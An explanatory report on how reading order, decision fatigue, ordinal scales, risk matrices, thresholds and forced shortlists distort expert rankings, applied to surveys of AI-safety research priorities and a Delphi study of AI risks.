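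Chen and colleagues applied this reasoning to three groups of professionals. The largest data set covered 150,357 asylum decisions by 357 American immigration judges. Courts assign these cases at random, and judges take them in the order of filing. Judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. The difference was as large as 3.3 points in some groups of cases, such as those before judges who granted about half of all applications.

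They converted such figures into a share of decisions that would have gone the other way:

share reversed = 2 × d × a × (1 − a)

Here *a* is the overall approval rate and *d* is the drop in the approval rate after an approval. The factor of 2 accounts for the extra approvals that the bias produces after rejections. With an approval rate of 29% and a drop of 0.5 points, the formula gives 0.2%, or about 300 of the 150,357 cases. The court may have deported some of these people because of the decision in somebody else's case. For the judges with the strongest bias, Chen and colleagues put the share at 2%.

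The effect was larger in an experiment with loan officers in India. The experimenters shuffled the loan files, and the officers knew that no real loan depended on their answers, so a quota is unlikely to explain the result. Among officers on flat pay who approved a moderate share of loans, up to 9% of decisions changed because of the previous one. Stronger rewards for accuracy and more time spent on a file both reduced the effect. Baseball umpires also tended to make the opposite call from their previous one, and pitch-location measurements showed that these were mistakes.

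In all three groups, the most recent decision mattered more than the general share of recent approvals, which is evidence against quotas as the explanation. Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy but could not exclude contrast effects. These two explanations differ mainly in whether the bias arises before or after the person sees the next case, which a record of decisions doesn't show.

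In similar tests on the research panel, Criscuolo and colleagues found that two funded proposals in a row reduced the next award somewhat more than one did. The gambler's fallacy predicts this, but the evidence was weak (one-sided p = 0.07). Awards tended to be larger after a stronger proposal and smaller after one that drew critical comments, which looks more like consistency than contrast. The effect of an earlier approval roughly halved after one further proposal and was undetectable after two. It also remained when they allowed for the money left in the budget, which the firm often struggled to spend anyway, so they doubt that quotas explain it. They found some signs of learning too, but learning did not account for the whole effect.

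Criscuolo and colleagues' case against quotas has a weak point. The secretary grouped the booklet by practice area, so the previous proposal often came from the same field as the next one, while proposals further back were more likely to come from another. If a panel felt it had just given the bridge engineers enough, that feeling would also produce an effect that fades with distance. The researchers controlled for the number of proposals in each field and for fields with money set aside, but those controls may not capture such a feeling.

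The study also covers a single firm, whose panel decided by consensus without a scoring system. A funder whose reviewers score every proposal against fixed criteria might see a smaller effect. The firm kept little information on project outcomes, so nobody can tell whether the panel rejected better projects than it funded.

### Being read first

Learning the standard should mainly affect scores at the start of a pile. Bian, Greenberg and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Good to Go First?* with an innovation fund in Beijing that awards grants to young technology companies. According to *After you. No, really*, HKU Business School's summary of the research, the data covered 400 evaluators and 2,938 proposals from 2016 and 2017. Software assigned each proposal to five evaluators, who could not talk to each other and scored each proposal out of 100 before moving on. The same proposal could come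 first for one evaluator and tenth for another, so the researchers could compare its scores in different positions.

Evaluators scored the first proposal they read more than 8% lower than later ones. According to Bian and colleagues' abstract, a company read first needed total assets in the top tenth to match the score of a company in the bottom tenth that was not read first. This comparison makes the penalty look large partly because a company's assets had little influence on its score. If one of five evaluators reads a proposal first and marks it 8% lower, its average falls by only 1.6%. A drop that small would lose a company its grant only if its score was near the funding cutoff.

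Bian and colleagues think evaluators avoid extreme marks until they have a sense of the competing proposals, which means starting with low scores when few proposals can win. Evaluators with venture capital experience were harsher in general and especially harsh on the first proposal.

Coming first can help or hurt. HKU Business School notes that candidates at the top of a ballot paper can gain votes, while figure skaters do better if they perform later. Which position helps may depend on whether people choose from a list or score one item after another. O'Brien and colleagues randomized the order in their survey of AI research, so no one area always came first, but each area had too few ratings for good and bad positions to even out reliably.

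### Fatigue and the parole judges

The best-known evidence for fatigue comes from two Israeli parole boards. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges over 50 days. The judges considered 14 to 35 cases a day, spending about six minutes on each, and took two food breaks. They ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of each session. The rate fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions had worn the judges down until they settled for the easiest outcome, leaving the prisoner where he was.

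The researchers gave reasons to think that the order of cases did not cause the pattern in the rulings. The order depended mostly on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the judge decided when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case. The pattern also remained after the researchers allowed for the crime, earlier imprisonment and time served.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed this after interviewing people involved in the hearings, including a judge. They reported that prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, usually came last in a session. The boards also tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they took legal representation into account, but they did not report whether it was as steep.

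Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that an unbiased judge could produce much of the pattern. Favourable rulings took longer, averaging 7.4 minutes against 5.2 for unfavourable ones. Glöckner simulated a judge who works in hour-long sessions and does not start a case that would run over. The 10,000 simulated cases came in random order, and 36% deserved a favourable ruling. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases are short enough to start, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones, so only about 13% of the cases that still fit are favourable. The judge leaves the long cases until after the break, which also raises the success rate at the start of the next session.

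This requires the judge to estimate how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. Glöckner also simulated a judge who could not do this and still found a smaller decline of about 15 percentage points, because Danziger and colleagues had left out the last 5% of cases in each session, which were disproportionately long and favourable.

Glöckner estimates that time management could account for 15 to 45 points of the observed fall of about 60 points in favourable rulings. In the simulation, sessions started at about 45% favourable rulings instead of the observed 65%, and time management does little to explain the high rate at the very start of the day. The original data are not available for further checks.

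The size of the effect is a reason to doubt it. It corresponds to a standardised difference of 1.96, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect, whereas a replication project in 23 laboratories found an effect of mental depletion close to zero (0.04). Lakens (2017), in *Impossibly hungry judges*, argues that no psychological mechanism could plausibly be so strong.

Later field evidence on decision fatigue is divided. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* presents evidence of it among a bank's credit officers, who received their cases from an automated queue they could not rearrange. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, found no evidence of it in the medical judgments of staff at a national telephone advice service.

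Criscuolo and colleagues relied partly on the parole study and the theory of mental depletion when they predicted that the research panel's sequence effect would grow during a meeting. The effect did grow, but they measured a proposal's position in the meeting, not how tired the members were. The growth might also occur because a panel that has already funded twenty projects becomes reluctant to fund another. Their check on the remaining budget does not rule this out, because it tested the average effect and not its growth during a meeting.

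## Scoring scales, product scores and thresholds

Even if reading order causes no problems and every reviewer judges every proposal while rested and by the same standard, the organiser still has to turn the answers into a ranking. The nine invented panellists ranked their options directly, but most real panels answer on a scale, such as one from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The organiser numbers the answers, averages them, sometimes multiplies one average by another, and then sets a cut-off. A different convention at any of these steps can put different items at the top without any panellist changing their mind.

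### Order without distance

A five-point agreement scale is ordinal, which means it records only the order of the answers. Someone who ticks "strongly agree" agrees more than someone who ticks "agree", but the answers don't show how much more, or whether that step is as large as the one from "neutral" to "agree". Numbering the answers 1 to 5 is a convention, and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 would record the same order.

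Average scores depend on the numbers assigned to the answers. Suppose three experts all answer "agree" on one item, while on another, two answer "strongly agree" and one answers "strongly disagree". On the usual scale of 1 to 5, the first item has the higher average, 4 to 3.67. If "strongly agree" counts as 6, the second item has the higher average, 4.33 to 4.

Products of averages are even more fragile. If the organiser scores answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, every average falls by one and the averages stay in the same order, but the order of the products can change. On the 1 to 5 scale, an item that averages 5 for importance and 2 for tractability has a product of 10, so it ranks above an item with averages of 4 and 2.4, whose product is 9.6. On the 0 to 4 scale, the same answers give 4 × 1 = 4 and 3 × 1.4 = 4.2, so the second item ranks higher.

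A line of algebra explains the reversal. If I and T are the two averages on the 1-to-5 scale, then

(I − 1) × (T − 1) = I × T − (I + T) + 1

Counting from 0 therefore subtracts the sum of the two averages from the product. Among items with equal products, those with the most unequal averages have the largest sums and lose the most, so counting from 1 instead of 0 favors items that are very important but hard to make progress on.

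Multiplication is safe for quantities with a true zero, such as deaths or dollars, because zero means there is none of the thing. "Strongly disagree" doesn't mean that. On the usual 1-to-5 numbering, if everyone strongly disagrees that an item matters and strongly agrees that it is easy, it scores 1 × 5 = 5 and ranks above an item rated 2 on both questions, which scores 4.

### Likelihood times impact

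Risk managers have multiplied ordinal scores for decades. A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood against impact. A team places each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour or score sets the risk's priority. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a study of safety analysis for electric aircraft, describes risk matrices as the most widespread risk management tools. It notes that the international risk management standard ISO 31000 recommends them, and that people value them because they are easy to understand and prompt discussion.

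The risk analyst Anthony Cox published a mathematical critique of risk matrices in 2008, and the dispute has continued since, according to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021). His best-known estimate, quoted in *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), is that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

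To see where the errors come from, suppose a five-by-five matrix has likelihood bands 20 percentage points wide and impact bands 20 million dollars wide, and each risk's score is its two band numbers multiplied together.

| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 21% | $41 million | 2 × 3 = 6 | $8.6 million |
| Q | 39% | $59 million | 2 × 3 = 6 | $23.0 million |
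| R | 21% | $61 million | 2 × 4 = 8 | $12.8 million |

P and Q get the same score although Q's expected loss is almost three times P's. Cox called this fault range compression. R ranks above Q although R's expected loss is little more than half of Q's.

Matrices do worst when frequent risks are mild and rare ones are grave. For example, a two-by-two matrix might divide likelihood at 50% and loss at $50 million, and be applied to a list on which each risk's likelihood in per cent and loss in millions of dollars add up to 75. A risk with a 40% chance of losing $35 million is low on both scales, so the matrix rates it low, and its expected loss is $14 million. A risk with a 60% chance of losing $15 million is high on likelihood, so the matrix rates it medium, although its expected loss is only $9 million. The matrix misorders every pair of a low-rated and a medium-rated risk on this list, so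 tossing a coin would rank them better. The example is extreme, but lists of AI risks do mix common harms, such as toxic content, with rarer and much graver ones, such as biological weapons.

### The "promise" of a research direction

In their survey of research priorities, O'Brien and colleagues also multiplied two average scores and called the product an area's "promise". The table shows the four highest-ranked areas and the sixth, which had the most raters.

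| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception and related behaviour | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
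| Detecting unmeasured or latent capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

Only three experts rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had answered "agree" instead of "strongly agree", the average would have been 4.67 and the product would have dropped by 1.42 points to 19.83, putting the area third. The same change would lower the product of the area with 16 raters by only 0.27. Four experts rated the top area's tractability, so at least one of them left its importance blank.

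Numbering the scales from 0 would also change the ranking. Research on how language models reason, which averaged 5.00 and 3.50, would drop from 12th to 14th, behind work on validating interpretability methods and on evaluation methodology. Access control, which limits who and what can reach a model's parameters, would drop from 44th to 48th. These shifts are small, and the very top of the list is less sensitive to the numbering than to individual answers.

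Multiplying the averages also discards the link between each expert's two answers. Suppose one expert rates an area 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another rates it 1 and 5. Each expert's own answers multiply to 5. But both averages are 3, so the area scores 9, the same as if both experts had answered 3 to both questions. An area that two experts think unpromising for opposite reasons can therefore rank above areas that both consider slightly better.

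Averages also hide disagreement. Twelve experts rated the tractability of building AI systems whose safety can be formally verified. Their average was 3.33, close to "neutral", with a reported variance of 2.97. Only one set of twelve ratings fits both figures: five 5s, one 4, two 3s, one 2 and three 1s. Five experts therefore strongly agreed that 10 million dollars would bring measurable progress, and three strongly disagreed. A funder who saw that split might reasonably ask both sides for their reasons, but would have little reason to do so after seeing only the average and the item's rank of 45th.

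High scores were also common. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* cites an analysis by the risk measurement author Douglas Hubbard in which three-quarters of all answers on five-point scales were 3s or 4s. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents gave higher scores, perhaps because they had chosen the fields they rated, and 40 of the 76 ranked areas averaged at least 4 for importance. Scores this high leave little room to separate important areas from very important ones.

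The published list contains the fifteen areas with the highest products, although O'Brien and colleagues write that each of the fifteen averaged at least 4 on both questions. Safety in interactions between several AI agents averaged 3.86 for tractability, and work on how language models reason averaged 3.50. Applying the stated rule to the full results would replace these two with the areas that ranked 16th and 19th, on communication between agents and on aligning AI with a plurality of values.

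The other cut-off, which required at least three ratings on each question, removed 29 of the 105 areas, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, and every area on AI systems that are not language models. One of the 29 was research on ways to prevent AI from concentrating power. Concentrated power was the second most common top concern among the experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. A funder who reads only the ranking will not find the subject and could easily take its absence for a low score.

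### What the definitions favour

The wording of the two statements determines what kind of research can score well. The importance statement sets a single threshold for harm, at 100 deaths or 10 billion dollars, so an area that would prevent serious industrial accidents can earn the same "strongly agree" as one that would greatly reduce the chance of human extinction. The answers measure how sure experts are that an area passes the threshold, not how far it exceeds it.

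The statement also assumes success, so an expert may rate an area as highly important while expecting nobody ever to solve it. The tractability question doesn't measure the probability of a solution either, because it asks whether about 10 million dollars over two years would bring "significant, measurable" progress, which can fall far short of a solution. The product therefore doesn't estimate expected benefit, which would be the probability of a solution multiplied by its value.

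A limit of two years and 10 million dollars favors work that is cheap, quick and easy to measure. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities fit that description and did well, but securing the hardware and software that AI runs on does not fit it. Access control tied for third on importance, at 4.75, but its average tractability of 2.75 left it 44th overall. Protecting the supply chain of chips and code ranked 41st, with 4.57 for importance and 3.00 for tractability. Preventing a model from copying itself to outside computers ranked 58th.

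O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions work against research that needs more time or money, and they list nine areas with large gaps between importance and tractability for funders with larger budgets. They defend the 10 million dollar figure as a practical amount for people who have to decide soon. That is fair, but a funder with ten times the money cannot work out its own ranking from the answers, because an expert who disagreed with the tractability statement may have thought either that 10 million was too little or that no amount would help.

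### The five levels of harm

The Delphi study avoided some of these problems because its experts stated probabilities, which are real quantities, by spreading 100 points over five levels of harm. The levels are still ordinal. Saeri and colleagues described each level for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here in shortened form.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
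|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities |
| 2, minor | Injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
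| 5, catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The main ranking uses the average level of harm. A risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm scores 3. A risk with an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic also scores 3, although it might kill more than a million people and the first would kill fewer than a hundred.

The published order ranks risks by average severity, and ranking them by probability of catastrophe would change it. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks all had an average severity of 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe if governments and companies carry on as they are were 21.5%, 16.6% and 21.0%. False information came fifth with a 12.8% chance, while AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones had a chance of about 17% and didn't make the top five.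 A funder concerned with the worst outcomes would need the order by probability of catastrophe, though one concerned with typical harm might prefer the averages.

Some harms in the same row seem oddly matched. An authoritarian takeover shares a row with a loss of 100 million dollars, and election interference shares one with a loss of 10,000 dollars. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms in a row may not be equally bad, and suggest that a lasting authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Experts also chose which kind of harm to consider, so two who agreed about a risk could put their points on different levels.

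Thresholds that pair deaths with financial losses raise a similar problem. The Delphi study's threshold for catastrophe, one million deaths or 100 billion dollars, works out at 100,000 dollars per death. O'Brien and colleagues' definition of severe harm, 100 deaths or 10 billion dollars, works out at 100 million dollars per death, a thousand times as much. Neither team presents its figures as an exchange rate. But the Delphi study's money threshold is much easier to reach than its death threshold, so some of the probability that experts assigned to catastrophe may refer to financial losses and not to mass death.

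The team raised that threshold from 10 billion dollars during pilot testing, after six experts who talked through their answers aloud found it too low. Estimates already put the yearly damage from some of the listed harms above 10 billion dollars, and studies of global catastrophes tend to start at 100 billion. The change left a gap in the scale, since a loss of 50 billion dollars is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues kept the gap because they judged that a sixth level would burden experts more than it would help.

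An expert's score also depends on whether they count losses per year or over the whole study period. One participant wrote that sensible precautions would struggle to keep the damage from discriminatory AI "under $20 billion annually". Over the study's five years, $20 billion a year comes to exactly $100 billion, so this person appears to have totalled the losses over the whole period. An expert counting yearly losses would have put the same damage in the gap in the scale.

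Another participant asked whether to count all the harm or only what AI adds to the harm that would happen anyway. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results online, a reader similarly asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk, not only AI. The reader suggested that if they changed little, experts might be attributing existing dangers to AI.

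MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, the study's interactive results page, describes its bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic". But each expert divided 100 points among all five levels, so a bar of 21.5% means that experts on average gave catastrophe a 21.5% chance, not that about a fifth of them expect one.

### Why no risk fell below 5%

Even assuming sensible precautions, the Delphi panel's minimum is 5%. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 for forecasting tournaments, so the panel's minimum is about 14 times the highest tournament estimate.

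Partition dependence is one possible cause, since experts who shift their estimates a quarter of the way towards an even split would report 5% for a catastrophe they think impossible. Under the same assumption, we can calculate the experts' underlying beliefs from the other published figures.

| Risk and scenario | Reported chance of catastrophe | Belief, if experts leaned a quarter of the way |
|---|---|---|
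| Dangerous capabilities, no new precautions | 21.5% | 22% |
| Dangerous capabilities, sensible precautions | 12% | 9% |
| Competition between developers, sensible precautions | 7% | 3% |
| A risk at the 5% minimum | 5% | 0% |

The even split could therefore account for all of the lowest figures but almost none of the highest, which are already near 20%. A 22% chance is still more than 60 times the highest tournament estimate, so something else must explain most of that gap.

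The definitions differ widely. One of the tournaments counted only events that killed at least 800 million people, while the Delphi study counted events that caused one million deaths, a loss of 100 billion dollars, or an equivalent harm of another kind. The panels differ too. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than forecasters with a good record, and that volunteers for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. They also report averages, which a few high answers can raise a lot. If three-quarters of a panel think a risk has no chance of causing a catastrophe and the rest say 20%, the average is 5%.

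They add that their figures agree "within an order of magnitude" with those on forecasting platforms, and cite a question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or 200 billion dollars in losses. That test is loose, since figures up to ten times too high would pass. Nobody has yet given comparable experts the same definition of catastrophe with different numbers of levels, which would show directly how much the five levels contribute. In the meantime, researchers could check the study's public data for a cluster of answers at exactly 20 points, or for many experts who gave 20 to every level. Either pattern would suggest the even split.

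### Asking for very small probabilities

The answer format can matter far more than the number of levels when the true probability may be tiny. On a percentage scale, an expert who thinks a catastrophe has a one in 10,000 chance would have to enter 0.01, and few people give answers that small.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve predictions, encountered the problem in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar and the institute, 169 people took part in four stages of forecasting and discussion from June to October 2022. Of these, 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 1% among the superforecasters, 6% among the experts, and 5% among 912 college graduates the institute also surveyed.

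The institute then questioned members of the same public sample again, this time showing them examples of low-probability events and letting them answer in odds ("one in X") instead of percentages. According to a comment under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, this lowered the estimates by six orders of magnitude, which would take 5% down to about one in 20 million.

Neither answer clearly reflects what these people believed. Percentages draw attention to the range from 1 to 99, as the commenter pointed out, so someone who wants to say "very unlikely" may settle on 1% or 5%. But a list of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, can pull answers down just as strongly, because extinction seems to belong among or below them. The institute also changed the format and the examples at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

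Whether experts would react the same way is unknown. An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be weaker in the tournament, because the experts there mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. The institute nevertheless listed better ways of asking for low-probability forecasts among its research topics in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

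The Delphi experts answered in percentage points and saw no reference events, the format that produced the higher figures among the public. Their knowledge of the field should have protected them somewhat. Still, their highest estimates are more believable as a ranking of risks than as literal probabilities, because a bias that affects every risk in the same way doesn't change their order. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

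### Changing only the scale

Medical researchers have tested rating scales more directly. In *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020) asked patients about to receive an artificial knee at five German hospitals how much 19 treatment goals, such as less pain or climbing stairs, mattered to them. Each of the 87 patients included in the results rated every goal on three scales, in random order. The options on the three-point scale were main goal, secondary goal and no goal. The five-point scale ran from "very important" to "this does not apply to me", and the nine-point scale was numeric.

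A goal reached consensus if enough patients gave it a top rating ("main goal", "very important" or a score of 7 to 9). The table shows how many of the 19 goals reached consensus in the first of two surveys.

| Patients who had to give a top rating | Three-point scale | Five-point scale | Nine-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 60% | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| More than 70% | 15 | 9 | 16 |
| More than 75% | 14 | 6 | 15 |
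| More than 80% | 11 | 1 | 15 |
| More than 90% | 4 | 0 | 11 |

At the 75% threshold the researchers had chosen in advance, the same patients endorsed 14, 6 or 15 goals, depending on the scale. The scale mattered more as the threshold rose. At 80%, a team would have kept one goal using a five-point scale and fifteen using a nine-point scale.

A result from Ireland seems to contradict this. Remus, Smith and Wuytack (2021), in *Methodology in core outcome set (COS) development*, randomly assigned the 205 participants in a three-round Delphi survey about pelvic pain in pregnancy to a five-point or a nine-point scale. Twice as many outcomes reached consensus on the five-point scale as on the nine-point scale, although the five-point scale had been by far the strictest in the German study.

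The two results are consistent once we account for which answers counted as a yes. On the five-point scale, the German researchers accepted only the top point, a fifth of the scale, while the Irish researchers accepted 4 and 5, two-fifths of it. Both accepted 7 to 9 on the nine-point scale, which is a third. In both studies, more items passed on the scale where a larger share of the points counted as a yes. This share is only a rough guide, because the labels differed as well. A patient may hesitate to call climbing stairs a "main goal", without which the operation would be a failure, but still give it an 8.

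The choice of scale had a limited practical effect in the Irish study. Stakeholders met in person to vote on the outcomes that had passed on either scale, and chose five. All five had reached consensus on the five-point scale, and four of them on the nine-point scale. A final meeting can correct much of the distortion a scale introduces, provided the affected items haven't already been removed.

Neither study identifies a best scale. Lange and colleagues had patients answer twice, up to two weeks apart, and the two answers matched 88.5% of the time on the three-point scale, 75.3% on the five-point scale and 67.8% on the nine-point scale. But patients are more likely to repeat an answer by chance when they have only three options. On weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses, the nine-point scale scored highest at 0.78, followed by the three-point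 scale at 0.63 and the five-point scale at 0.47. Lange and colleagues still recommended the three-point scale, because doctors can act on "main goal" more easily than on a score of 7. Patients liked the five-point scale most.

### How much agreement counts as consensus

The Delphi study of AI risks set no consensus threshold for severity because its experts assessed severity by giving probabilities. The paper contains two versions of the threshold for ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it. Both require at least 90% of ratings to lie within one point of the median, the middle rating. The main text also requires more than 60% of experts to choose the median itself, while a supplement requires more than 50%. If 37 of 40 experts were within one point of the median and 22 (55%) chose it exactly, the item would have consensus under the supplement's threshold but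 not the main text's.

Teams that use other statistics face less of a problem. *How to reach agreement* (2023) compares three ways of ranking outcomes from the final ratings in two medical Delphi studies, one on newborn care and one on gastroschisis, a birth defect of the abdominal wall. Ranking by mean, median or share of high scores made no significant difference to how well the top of the ranking predicted the final list. The results differed more between the studies. On a measure where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, all three methods scored about 0.8 to 0.9 for newborn care and 0.2 to 0.3 for gastroschisis. However, the lists were so small that the comparison could have detected only a large difference between the methods.

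The ends of a scale cause a less obvious problem in interpreting consensus. Saeri and colleagues found consensus on 81% of ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", the highest point, but on 14% with a median of "moderately vulnerable". They concluded that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable.

The scale could produce much of this difference by itself. Suppose opinions about two groups follow bell curves, both with a standard deviation of one point, and experts round to the nearest available answer. If the curve is centred on 3, about 38% of experts answer 3 and 87% answer within one point of it, so the group misses both requirements. If it is centred on 5, everyone who would have gone higher also answers 5. About 69% then answer 5 and 93% answer 4 or 5, which is enough for consensus under either version of the rule. The experts disagree just as much about both groups,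 but less of the disagreement appears in their answers about the second because the scale stops at 5.

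## Forced shortlists

Experts often rate every item highly when they can. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, more than half of the ranked research areas averaged at least 4 out of 5 for importance, and patients in the trial by Brookes and colleagues rated nearly every clinical outcome essential. An organiser can prevent this by limiting how many items each panellist can choose. In a top-k vote, such as a question that asks for three top concerns, each panellist names k items, and the items named most often win.

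A forced shortlist is quick to fill in and makes experts choose. But someone has to decide its length, and on a divided panel that decision can determine the result.

### One panel, three shortlists

The nine invented panellists have fixed rankings of four research directions. The table shows each direction's Borda count and the number of votes it gets when each panellist may name one, two or three directions.

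| Direction | Name one | Name two | Name three | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, interpretability | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| B, capability evaluations | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| C, model security | 1 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| D, multi-agent safety | 2 | 4 | 7 | 13 |

Interpretability gets the most votes when each panellist names one priority, capability evaluations when each names two, and model security when each names three. Interpretability falls from first place to last as the shortlist grows, because four panellists rank it first and four rank it last, so it gains only one vote. Model security is the first choice of only one panellist, but nobody ranks it last, so every panellist includes it when naming three of the four priorities.

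The Borda count is the sum of the other three columns. A panellist's first choice appears on all three shortlists, the second on two and the third on one, so they score three, two and one points.

A single shortlist doesn't record the order of the risks on it, so a panellist's overwhelming first choice counts the same as a third risk added to fill the form. It also doesn't distinguish among the risks left off. In a top-3 vote on 24 risks, a risk that every panellist ranks fourth gets no votes, while one that a quarter of them rank first and the rest rank last could win. Shortlists don't record strength of preference either, but neither do full rankings.

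The missing lower choices matter when the list changes after the vote. In *Mathematics and Voting*, the mathematician Donald Saari (2008) imagines 30 members of a university department who each name their favourite of four job candidates. A gets nine votes, B eight, C seven and D six. Then C takes a job elsewhere. Five of C's supporters prefer D to the other two and two prefer B, so a second vote would reverse the order of the remaining candidates, with eleven votes for D, ten for B and nine for A. A funder could face the same problem if it learned that another foundation already pays for the research that came third. It couldn't work out the new result from the shortlists alone.

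### How many rankings one panel can yield

Top-k votes and the Borda count are what Saari calls positional rules. Such a rule gives a fixed number of points for each place in a panellist's ranking, and never more for a lower place than for a higher one. With four items, a top-2 vote gives 1, 1, 0 and 0 points.

In *Millions of Election Outcomes from a Single Profile* (1991), Saari developed a geometric method for finding every ranking that one profile can yield under different positional rules. His 2008 article states the limit exactly. With n items, no profile yields more than

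(n − 1) × (n − 1)!

different rankings without ties, where (n − 1)! means all the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1 multiplied together. For every whole number from 1 up to that limit, some profile yields exactly that many. With four or more items, there is even a profile that lets every item finish in every place, from first to last, depending on the rule.

The limit is n! − (n − 1)!, where n! is the number of possible rankings of n items. One unchanged set of opinions can therefore yield all but 1/n of these rankings. For three items that is 4 out of 6, for four items 18 out of 24, and for ten items 3,265,920 out of 3,628,800. For the 24 risks in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, the limit is about 6 × 10²³.

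The nine panellists come close to the limit for four items. Apart from the scale of the points, every positional rule is a weighted mix of the three top-k votes:

score = p₁ × (votes when naming one) + p₂ × (votes when naming two) + p₃ × (votes when naming three)

Each weight is at least zero, and the weights add up to 1. Equal weights give the Borda count. Varying the weights produces 16 different rankings, and A, B and C can each finish anywhere from first to last.

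Only D can never finish first. D gets two votes to A's four when panellists name one risk, and seven to A's five when they name three, so D beats A only if p₃ is larger than p₁. D leads C by one vote when panellists name one risk and trails by two when they name three, so D beats C only if p₁ is more than twice p₃. These conditions can't both hold. An organiser who wanted D to win would need something other than a point scheme, such as a different list or a series of votes.

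The panel's one-to-one majorities run in a cycle, which might seem to explain why it is so easy to push around. But a pairwise winner does not prevent the problem. In another of Saari's examples, 11 voters choose among three candidates:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | B | A |

C beats both A and B head-to-head by six votes to five. But A wins with five votes if everyone names one candidate, and B wins with nine if everyone names two. Unlike these two methods, the Borda count elects C.

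### How often the rule matters

Saari's theorem shows what can happen for some profile, but real panels may rarely have such profiles. Saari and Tataru calculated the odds for three candidates and a very large electorate in which all six possible rankings are, on average, equally common. They found a 0.69 probability that the overall ranking depends on which positional rule is used.

That figure describes close contests, because the calculation assumes that the voters as a group favour nobody. It also counts any change in the ranking, including one that leaves the winner in place. Saari expects that the ranking will almost certainly change in close contests with more than five candidates, but offers no proof. He uses these results to argue for the Borda count, under which a candidate who loses every one-to-one vote can never finish first.

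Evidence from real ballots is more reassuring. *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods* (2007), by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues, examined four American Psychological Association elections in which members ranked five candidates. It compared Condorcet's head-to-head votes, the Borda count and a count of first choices. The three methods agreed more than theorists, who mostly study worst cases, had expected.

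The two bodies of work are compatible. If most voters broadly agree about who is strong and who is weak, any reasonable rule will find the same leaders. But four elections with thousands of voters and five candidates can't show how often the rules would agree with only 50 experts and 24 items. On a long list, some items near the cut-off are likely to be almost level, even when the leader is clear. A funder who backs ten items out of 24 should therefore worry more about the ninth, tenth and eleventh places than about the first.

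### The Delphi panel's two lists

The Delphi study of AI risks asked experts to estimate severity and, separately, to choose up to three risks they were "most concerned about causing harm" over the next five years. The table shows every risk that ranked in the top five on either question.

| Risk | Share naming it a top concern | Average severity (1 to 5) | Experts claiming the field |
|---|---|---|---|
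| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | 3.49 | 84 |
| Concentrated power | 23.5% | 3.47 | 80 |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% | not in top five | 96 |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% | not in top five | 112 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% | 3.49 | 120 |
| Competition between developers | not in top five | 3.49 | 68 |
| False information | not in top five | 3.44 | 71 |

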